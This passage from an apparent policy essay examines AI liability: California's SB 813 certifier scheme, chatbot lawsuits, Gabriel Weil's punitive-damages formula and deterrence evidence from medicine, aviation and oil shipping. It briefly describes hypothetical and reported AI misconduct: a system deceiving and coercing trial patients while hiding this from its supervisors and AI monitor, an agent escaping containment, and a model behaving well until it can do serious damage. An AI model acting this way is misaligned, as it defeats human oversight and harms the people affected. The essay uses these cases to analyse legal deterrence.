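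- In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

The first version had obvious faults. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier, that certifiers would audit their own independence, and that the attorney general could not alter their plans. A complete defence would also have weakened the incentive to take care. In the previous section's example, a safeguard saved the developer $120 million a year in expected damages, so the developer would buy it if it cost $100 million. With a complete defence, the saving would be zero, and the developer would buy the safeguard only if the certifier required it.

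The final version has the opposite problem, because developers don't have to hire a certifier, and if they do, a court may disregard the resulting evidence. OpenAI supported the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), but developers now have little legal reason to use it. The law also starts slowly, since California has until January 2028 to write the criteria for certifiers. Moses, however, gives the date as May 2027, after Newsom ordered agencies to hurry.

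A Connecticut law passed in spring 2026 sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five certifiers. Certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers.

Amodei rejects giving developers legal protection in exchange for certification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance with AI law "should not protect AI companies from liability", and agrees. However, a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something for joining. If certification is compulsory, the state doesn't need to limit victims' right to sue to get developers to take part.

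### Who chooses and pays the certifier

Whether compulsory or voluntary, these schemes would generally let developers choose and pay the body that judges them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to how credit-rating agencies were chosen before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold securities could choose the agency most likely to give a good rating, so agencies competed by being lenient. An AI certifier would face the same temptation, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a customer could ruin it.

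Supporters of private certification reply that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the certifier's technical judgments, and with that expertise they would have less reason to delegate. This objection is good but not decisive, because checking a sample of a certifier's tests takes fewer experts than running all of them, and an agency can punish a certifier for hiding results without knowing how to make a model safe.

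They also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has a good reputation even though manufacturers pay it to test their products. Weil notes that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He adds that an unsafe toaster would usually burn the people who bought it, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Weil would have insurers do the verification, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

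SB 813 lets a certifier charge the developer market rates but bars payment that depends on the result. This modest safeguard rules out a bonus for passing a model, but a certifier may still want to please the developer to win repeat business.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the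 limit, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. It also concerned pollutants that a second auditor could measure again, and the risk of a catastrophe is harder to check that way. But it shows that third-party auditing can improve a great deal without making auditors liable for the harm. California could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund without knowing much more about AI than it does now.

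A certifier that didn't depend on a developer's fees would still depend on the developer for access. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A common fund could pay for the credits, but only a legal right of access would let a certifier investigate an unwilling developer.

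## Liability for harm caused by AI

A government can offer certified developers legal protection only because they can already be held liable. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, and it covers AI companies without any new statute. Lawyers in the chatbot suits that multiplied in 2025 rely on traditional theories of liability, according to Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025).

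### What a plaintiff has to prove

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app let people talk to AI versions of fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after growing attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. One of her claims was negligence, which requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

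Character.AI argued that it owed the boy no duty because it had no special relationship with him. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claim go ahead. Under Florida law a company owes a duty if it creates a foreseeable risk that it can control, and she held that releasing the app created such a risk. Duty is harder to establish when a user hurts somebody else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist make a pathogen would probably make the same argument.

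Breach means falling short of reasonable care, so the plaintiff usually has to name a precaution the company should have taken. With ordinary software, an expert can point to the faulty code. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's admission that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. Without that knowledge, it is hard to show what a safer design would have been.

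A developer can't escape liability for negligence merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat owner for having no working radio. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. They infer that voluntary safety standards already carry legal weight. The safety frameworks that California requires developers to publish could carry more, since a plaintiff can quote the company's own account of what care requires. But current law does not count declining to build or release a system at all as a reasonable precaution, so a negligence suit can't challenge the decision to build or release it, which may be the most important one.

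Causation is often the hardest part to prove. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in California, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury would have to decide whether he would have killed himself without the chatbot.

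More than one company may also have contributed to the harm. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Conway let Garcia sue Google as well as Character.AI because the complaint alleged that Google had built the underlying model and later supplied specially tailored computing services. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build on it. The allegations against Google were more specific than that, but the ruling still gives model suppliers reason to worry.

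A death counts as damage in tort law, but political disinformation generally doesn't, and Weil accepts that tort law cannot deal with it. Even for deaths, compensation falls short. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. Weil told the podcast host Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that tort awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what life was worth to the person who died, so a developer that paid every judgment in full would still pay for less than the harm it did.

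### What each kind of liability rewards

In an invented example, a model causes $60 million of harm a year. Standard tests, which every rival runs, cost $5 million and cut the harm to $40 million. A new monitoring method that nobody else uses costs another $10 million and would cut the harm to $15 million.

Under negligence, a developer that runs the standard tests will probably owe nothing, so the new method saves it nothing. It would have a reason to buy the method only if it feared that a court might find it negligent for going without it, as with the tugboat's radio. Under strict liability, the developer buys the method because it costs $10 million and saves $25 million.

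American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Weil wants them to treat training and deploying advanced AI systems the same way. A judge, not a jury, would decide whether these activities qualify as abnormally dangerous.

Product liability falls between the two. A manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. This rule is strict when the defect is a manufacturing error, such as a loose wire in one toaster. But when the plaintiff objects to the design of every toaster, many courts require proof that a safer design was feasible, which makes the case resemble negligence. The developer in the example would then be liable only if the plaintiff's experts knew about the new monitoring method, which gives it a reason not to disclose safety research it has decided not to use. California law is more favorable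 to plaintiffs because, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Product liability claims against chatbot makers assume that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review, and American courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's features, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction also gives companies an odd incentive to favour age checks over making their models reliably safe to talk to, because age checks are much cheaper and a court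 following Conway would most readily penalise their absence.

### What the courts have ruled on chatbots

Conway ruled only that Garcia's case could go forward, assuming her allegations were true. Conway was "not prepared" to say at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech, so her ruling left open whether the US Constitution protects it. If it does, many such claims could fail. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. University of Florida's *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that the parties agreed to settle, so the case will probably not resolve the question.

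OpenAI is now the main defendant. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or encouraged suicide. The cases arise from the GPT-4o model, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which is on the plaintiffs' side. In April a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, but OpenAI had argued only that the case was too similar to one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Neither decision settled whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

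On October 13 and 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for saying its products were safe when they were not. The issues closest to catastrophic risk are the Hugging Face attack, which the suits mention, and the testing of autonomous agents, over which Iowa brings a separate claim.

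Liability for deception can discourage developers from making safety pledges. The states count OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research as part of its "façade of safety". A developer could reduce its exposure by keeping such pledges, but it would cost less not to make them.

### Why the copyright case moved faster

The largest known payment by an AI developer concerned copyright rather than safety. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The law firm Edelson (2026) calls this the largest reported recovery in an AI copyright case. The agreement came about 13 months after authors sued in August 2024 and about four years after Anthropic started downloading the books in 2021.

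The authors' case against Anthropic moved quickly because they could skip the steps that are difficult for Garcia and the Raine family. The copied files were on Anthropic's computers. American copyright law also sets damages per work, normally from $750 to $30,000 and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement, so no author had to prove a loss. With about 480,000 books involved, Anthropic faced damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for about $3,000 a book, which some authors thought was too little. Their lawyers asked for about $319 million of the settlement fund in fees and costs, according to AI Law Wiki.

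The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but it did not stop the company from training models on books. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that such training was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic therefore paid for the piracy but not for the training, which was more valuable. It could also afford the payment, having raised $13 billion days earlier.

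Anthropic changed its behaviour before anyone sued. Alsup found that it had become wary of pirated books for legal reasons, and in 2024 it began buying and scanning printed ones. This is decent evidence for Weil's view that companies respond to the liability they expect, at least when the law is fairly clear and the safer course costs only millions. A legislature could imitate copyright law by setting fixed damages for each AI agent that escapes its test environment, with no proof of injury required, though this would be hard to distinguish from a fine.

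### European and federal law

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for anyone harmed by AI to prove their case. Courts could have demanded evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the providers had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It announced the decision in February 2025 and published the formal notice that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). One committee of the European Parliament had already called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

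The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive but kept a companion law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in October 2024, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, a question that divides American courts. Judges can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

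The directive covers death, injury (including psychological injury), damaged property and lost data, but only for individuals. A business that lost money to a rogue agent would have to rely on national law. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because strict liability is supposed to make developers look for undiscovered dangers, and the defence protects developers who don't.

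The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws. In November 2025, Faegre Drinker described a draft executive order that would have the Justice Department challenge them in court, and President Trump signed such an order the next month. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one targets AI statutes, whereas negligence law and much of product liability law come from judges. Congress could override both the statutes and the judge-made law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

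A federal safety law could block tort claims even if it doesn't mention them, because judges sometimes conclude that federal rules have displaced such claims. Weil would prevent this with a clause expressly preserving the right to sue. Developers may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content that other people post. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers text that the company's own model wrote, and plaintiffs avoid the issue where they can by suing over the product's design.

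### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

None of these laws would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. Weil proposes to collect part of the bill in advance, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. His argument has five premises:

- A developer takes enough care only if it expects to pay for all the harm it risks.
- Above some size, nobody can collect the damages, because the company is bankrupt or the courts no longer function.
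- The developer must therefore pay for that risk while it still can.
- Some smaller failures come from the same fault that could have caused a catastrophe, and precautions against them would reduce both dangers.
- After such a failure, a jury can roughly estimate the larger risk.

His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. It hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average damage of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred patients, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

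Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate. In the drug trial, S = $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × 1 = $20 million.

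EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable injuries. Suppose deception harmed half the patients, with an elasticity of 1, and a routine dosing error harmed the rest, with an elasticity of 0.2. EA is then 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total would still be $2 billion.

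In the example, the developer pays for the whole risk only if a failure like this was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the developer could expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this because CT is expected harm, which would fall to $1 million, so each patient would receive $200 million. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, in which case the developer would again pay too little.

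The corrected total is $20 billion, and a developer might be unable to pay that either. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. Weil would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable and raise it for companies that prove they can buy more cover. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for risks of harm above $100 billion.

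American law is a long way from allowing any of this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. The awards in the drug trial are 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Some precedent supports Weil. In 1993 the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limit.

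### Objections to the proposal

Weil admits that precautions against small harms may do nothing to prevent large ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. His safeguard is the elasticity term, which steers the money towards injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe. As the drug trial shows, however, the term only affects how the total is divided among plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.01, the ratio EP / EA would still be 1 and the developer would still pay $2 billion, even though there would be little reason to think that preventing those injuries would make a catastrophe less likely. To avoid this, a court would have to set a minimum elasticity before applying the formula.

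Most of the current chatbot suits would probably fall below any sensible minimum. Age checks and better responses to suicidal users would save lives, but they would hardly affect the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. The Hugging Face attack is a much better candidate, because containment that stops a small escape might stop a large one. But only someone with a compensable loss could bring that case, and a near miss may leave nobody with a significant loss.

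Courts may also estimate the risk badly. Filan asked whether juries could follow such a formula or would do what felt right. Weil replied that their estimates can be noisy as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers care about the average award they expect.

The reply fails when a company cannot pay the highest awards. Suppose nine juries in ten award nothing for a $2 billion risk and the tenth awards $20 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $10 billion would pay only $1 billion on average. Bias would also be hard to detect in estimates of something that has never happened. In the drug trial, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would support an award of $200 million, and one who put it at 2% would support $20 billion.

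Weil hopes that safety researchers will narrow the range. For each route to catastrophe, they would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of taking it and, if capable, how likely it is to do so. The total expected harm from these routes would be a minimum for N, because the researchers will have missed some. They could use the failure to decide which routes to examine, but not to raise the probabilities, because the developer did not know about the failure when it acted. This is fair to the developer, but juries lose much of the hindsight that was supposed to make them better informed than regulators.

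The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that uses a checklist of warning signs and raises damages for each one present. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and doubts that many of the items have yes-or-no answers. Hanson's formula would at least let a developer work out its potential liability in advance.

A more worrying objection is that developers would suppress the warning signs and leave the danger in place. Weil's formula partly prevents this. If the developer in the drug trial halved the number of injured patients without making the system any safer, CT would fall to $5 million, each remaining patient would receive $40 million, and the punitive total would stay at $2 billion. But if it eliminated all the visible injuries, there would be no plaintiffs and it would pay nothing, saving the $2 billion. A model that behaves well until it has a chance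 to do serious damage would also leave no earlier injuries to sue over, even if the developer hid nothing.

### Whether rules should lead

Weil was responding to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. By his account, they doubt that tort law can handle very large harms or keep up with the technology, and they worry that some developers will proceed carelessly whatever the legal risk. They also fear that strict liability would hinder innovation.

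Weil responds persuasively to the concern that strict liability would hinder innovation. Strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits to the developer. If the project has wider benefits, a government can subsidise those directly while still holding the developer liable for harm. A rule written by officials who misjudge the risk would also hinder innovation.

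Weil is less convincing on speed and on reckless developers, because his remedies, early legislation and compulsory insurance, are themselves rules. In the version of the insurance requirement he described to Filan, which he calls a bit of a hybrid, a regulator would set the amount of cover according to the worst harm it thought the model could do. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up the money, would be banned from deploying the model.

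Weil also accepts direct rules where lawsuits would not work. An American judgment may be worthless against a foreign developer, and even a liable company may be unable to keep a hostile state from stealing its models. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether officials can write rules that make frontier models safer. Weil is right that they cannot guarantee safety, but an imperfect rule can still be better than a lawsuit that nobody can bring. Rules should be the main way to address catastrophic risk, because the legal doctrines that would extend liability to it do not yet exist.

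Safety rules would also make lawsuits against developers easier to win. Today, a plaintiff has to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have run a particular test. If a safety statute required the test and the developer skipped it, many courts would treat the developer's breach of its duty of care as proven. The plaintiff would still have to show that skipping the test caused the harm.

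## What liability did to safety in medicine, aviation and oil shipping

A developer that expects to pay for harm should take more care, but evidence from other industries is mixed. Economists usually test the idea by comparing places where a law changed what defendants had to pay with places the law did not affect. Van Rooij and Brownlee, in *Does Tort Deter?*, call the results inconclusive. Studies of car crashes also disagree, even though crashes are common and well recorded. Some places replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, which ought to make drivers less careful. According to Engstrom (2015), in Jotwell's *Big Data and Deterrence*, some researchers found a marked rise in deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, while others found no effect in American states.

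### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states cap what a jury can award an injured patient for pain and suffering. These damages make up over half of a typical malpractice award, so a low cap removes much of the threat of liability. If that threat makes medicine safer, injuries should rise after a state adopts a cap.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries to hospital patients rose after states capped malpractice damages. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, using hospital records from 1999 to 2010. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, gives their main estimate as a 16% rise in preventable injuries, measured by 22 safety indicators. Malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. The injuries increased gradually, and deaths did not noticeably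 rise. The main weakness is that only five states changed their law, so something else in those states could be responsible, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge. Hospital billing records also miss some injuries.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) reached a different conclusion using hospital data from 1979 to 2005, which cover the wave of caps in the 1980s. It found that caps had no statistically significant effect on hospital deaths, avoidable admissions, injuries to mothers in childbirth or cancer screening. The estimates rule out large effects but not small ones. For example, they are consistent with a rise of up to 6.9% in preventable complications of childbirth.

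Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, had estimated a 6% rise in the same complications, so the two studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. They took a tenth of the birth records from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their tort laws, and compared births in the same county under different laws. Caps had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which supports the idea that doctors were taking less care. But most states with caps adopted them before 1989, so the estimate relies on a few later changes. The estimate also became less certain when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

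Their stronger result comes from changes to joint and several liability, which lets a patient with a claim against several defendants collect the full amount from the richest, often the hospital. Some states changed the rule so that a defendant could owe everything only if it was responsible for at least half of the harm, and preventable complications fell by 13%. Currie and MacLeod attribute this to doctors becoming more accountable for their own mistakes and less so for other people's. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review funded by a hospital association, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) count six results in which obstetric care improved after such changes, three with no effect and none in which it got worse.

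The same question arises when a small company builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's models. If injured patients could collect all their damages from Meta, the small company would have less reason to be careful. Dividing liability between the two companies would restore that incentive, but patients would not be fully compensated if the small company couldn't pay its share.

Most other malpractice studies found little evidence that liability improved safety. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 of them. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability and five found limited evidence of one. But Lakdawalla and Seabury (2009), in *The Welfare Effects of Medical Malpractice Liability*, used differences in the generosity of local juries and found that more liability modestly reduced mortality.

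Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, object that the review may have hidden a real effect by pooling changes in the law with much looser measures of legal risk, such as insurance premiums. The criticism is fair, but the most extreme test also supports the sceptics. Active-duty patients at American military hospitals cannot sue their doctors, and Courtemanche and Garuccio report that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care and had no detectable effect on birth outcomes.

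### Why malpractice law is a weak threat

Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, according to Engstrom, and one in six valid claims receives no payment. Roughly one negligent injury in 60 therefore leads to a payment. In Shavell's formula, q, the chance that victims sue, would be about 0.02.

An insurer usually makes even that payment. Currie and MacLeod note that claims seldom exceed a doctor's cover and that premiums depend on specialty and location, so a careful obstetrician pays the same as a careless one nearby. Doctors who are sued mostly lose time, peace of mind and reputation. Their reputation suffers because every payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search.

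Frakes and Jena offer another explanation. Courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows common practice faces little risk of liability, however large the damages might be. To test this, they studied about 14 states that replaced local custom with a national standard. In states where care had been worse than average, hospital deaths from selected conditions fell by 9% and preventable complications of childbirth by 42%. Care did not clearly worsen in states that had started above average.

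A 42% fall seems too large to come from a change in courtroom standards alone. States with poor care may have been catching up anyway, although Frakes and Jena found no sign of this before the standard changed. Some doctors may also have learned better practices from the new standard without fearing a lawsuit. Still, the result suggests that the standard of care the law sets can matter more than the size of the damages.

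Following industry custom protects AI developers from liability less than it protects doctors, as the tugboat case shows, but a statute that spelled out the required precautions could give developers similar protection.

### Small aircraft after 1994

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against the makers of planes that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. The law immediately covered about 65% of the fleet.

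Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used this cutoff in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* to measure how manufacturers' liability affects plane owners and pilots. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents change just after a plane turns 18, the change must come from its owner or pilot. Their 2008 working paper describes a sample of 20,000 planes, which they followed from 1982 to 2003 and matched with official accident records.

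Once a plane lost its liability protection, its chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners flew these planes less often and less at night, and they wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Most of the fall in accidents came from flying less and differently. This is an example of moral hazard, because the right to sue had acted as partial insurance against a crash.

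The study holds the design of the plane fixed, so it cannot measure whether the threat of lawsuits made manufacturers design safer planes, which is the effect that matters most for AI developers. It is therefore not evidence that liability makes products more dangerous. The size of the result also depends on the method, since a cruder comparison in the working paper gave a fall of 38%.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) argues that liability made flying less safe by reducing sales of new planes. It estimates that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The link between liability and lower sales is the weak point of the argument, because recession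 and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s. But something similar could happen with AI if liability delayed a safer model and customers kept using an older one.

Like a pilot, a business that gives an AI agent access to its bank account can prevent many accidents, and it may be less careful if the developer will pay for them. Courts can deal with this by reducing compensation for careless customers. People harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack usually have no control over the model, so moral hazard is a poor reason to protect developers from these victims' claims.

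### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990, which holds tanker owners strictly liable for clean-up and damage. It raised the limit on that liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, or from $15 million to $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule, and states can impose unlimited liability.

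The same Act required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a ship could tear its outer hull without losing its cargo. It phased out most single-hulled tankers between 1995 and 2015.

According to Coast Guard records, tankers spilled about 5 million gallons in US waters in 1990 and about 0.1 million in 1995. The totals for 1985 and 2000 were much closer, at about 0.7 million and 0.6 million. The size of the drop depends on which years are compared, because a single accident can account for most of a year's total, as the Mega Borg's did in 1990 and the Westchester's did in 2000.

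Worldwide figures are steadier. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, which advises on spills, counts those of more than 700 tonnes:

| Decade | Average number of large tanker spills a year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 |
| 1980s | 9.4 |
| 1990s | 7.7 |
| 2000s | 3.2 |
| 2010s | 1.8 |

Large spills fell most before the Act, as governments agreed stricter international rules on tanker design and operation. They fell again after 2000, when other countries were also phasing out single-hull tankers but generally had lower liability limits than the United States. Rules evidently prevented many spills without American levels of liability.

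In the United States, the timing helps to separate the effects of liability and double hulls. Few tankers had double hulls in the early 1990s, so the hulls cannot explain much of the improvement in those years. Liability might explain it, but so might the shock of the Exxon Valdez spill, the Act's requirement that shipowners prepare for spills, and luck.

Double hulls make spills smaller but don't stop ships from running aground, whereas liability should also make accidents rarer. In a 2011 study of vessel accidents, Yip, Talley and Jin estimated that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. Nobody has isolated the effect of liability as well, because every owner trading with the United States faced the new law at once and satellite navigation was improving at the same time. The evidence is therefore much better for the hull rule than for the liability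 rule, though liability may well have reduced spills too.

Higher liability also led Shell to say in 1990 that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports. If ships from poorer owners replace those of a company that can pay damages, a law that raises liability can weaken deterrence.

### Which conditions for deterrence AI meets

Liability is promising in oil shipping because the harm is traceable. A slick can usually be traced to a ship, and chemists can match the oil to its cargo. A plane crash leaves wreckage for official investigators to examine. In medicine, it is often hard to tell whether negligence or the illness caused the harm. AI falls in between, because a developer can check its logs to see what its chatbot told a user, but it has no logs of an open model running on someone else's computer.

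For liability to improve safety, lawsuits also have to be frequent enough that companies expect them. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate that about a third of small-plane accidents led to litigation, a far higher rate than in medicine. Chatbot developers now face regular suits over suicides and delusions, so liability has a reasonable chance of improving how chatbots treat vulnerable users. Developers have no similar history of smaller payments that would lead them to expect liability for a catastrophe.

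The defendant must also be able to pay and must feel the cost. Exxon could afford the billions of dollars it paid for its spill, but an AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe. Governments address this problem in other industries by requiring drillers to post bonds and nuclear operators to carry insurance.

Delay is the condition that AI is least likely to meet:

| Case | Time from harm to settlement or final award |
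|---|---|
| Average malpractice claim in the US national database | 6 years |
| Exxon Valdez, settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments | 2.5 years |
| Exxon Valdez, punitive damages for fishermen and other residents | 19 years |
| Anthropic, pirated books | About 4 years |
| Character.AI, death of Sewell Setzer | Just under 2 years |

The Alaskan residents won $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but Exxon appealed until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million. The court limited punitive damages in such maritime cases to the amount of compensation, which is another bad sign for Weil's formula.

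A company that discounts future payments at 10% a year treats a $100 million payment due in six years as a cost of about $56 million today, unless the court adds interest. The greater problem for AI is that a developer may release several generations of models before it pays damages for harm caused by the first. The race in Gan's model lasts 18 months, so a judgment six years after an accident would come too late to influence it.

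But a company can respond to a lawsuit it expects, and doctors did so quickly. When a court strikes down a limit on liability, patients injured while the limit was in force can often sue under the older, harsher rule. Currie and MacLeod found that doctors performed fewer caesareans in the year before courts struck down limits, apparently because they expected the rulings. They found no such response before new limits took effect, which makes sense because those limits did not apply to earlier injuries. The estimates support Weil's argument for settling the law early, though only some were statistically significant. Doctors knew roughly which rule would replace the old one, whereas an AI developer cannot yet tell whether a court will apply negligence or strict liability to an escaped agent.

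## Harm larger than the company can pay for

A lawsuit cannot cost a company more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take all their money.

In an invented example, a $200 million safeguard halves the 1% annual chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A developer with $20 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, and it does not buy it. The developer would need $40 billion of assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

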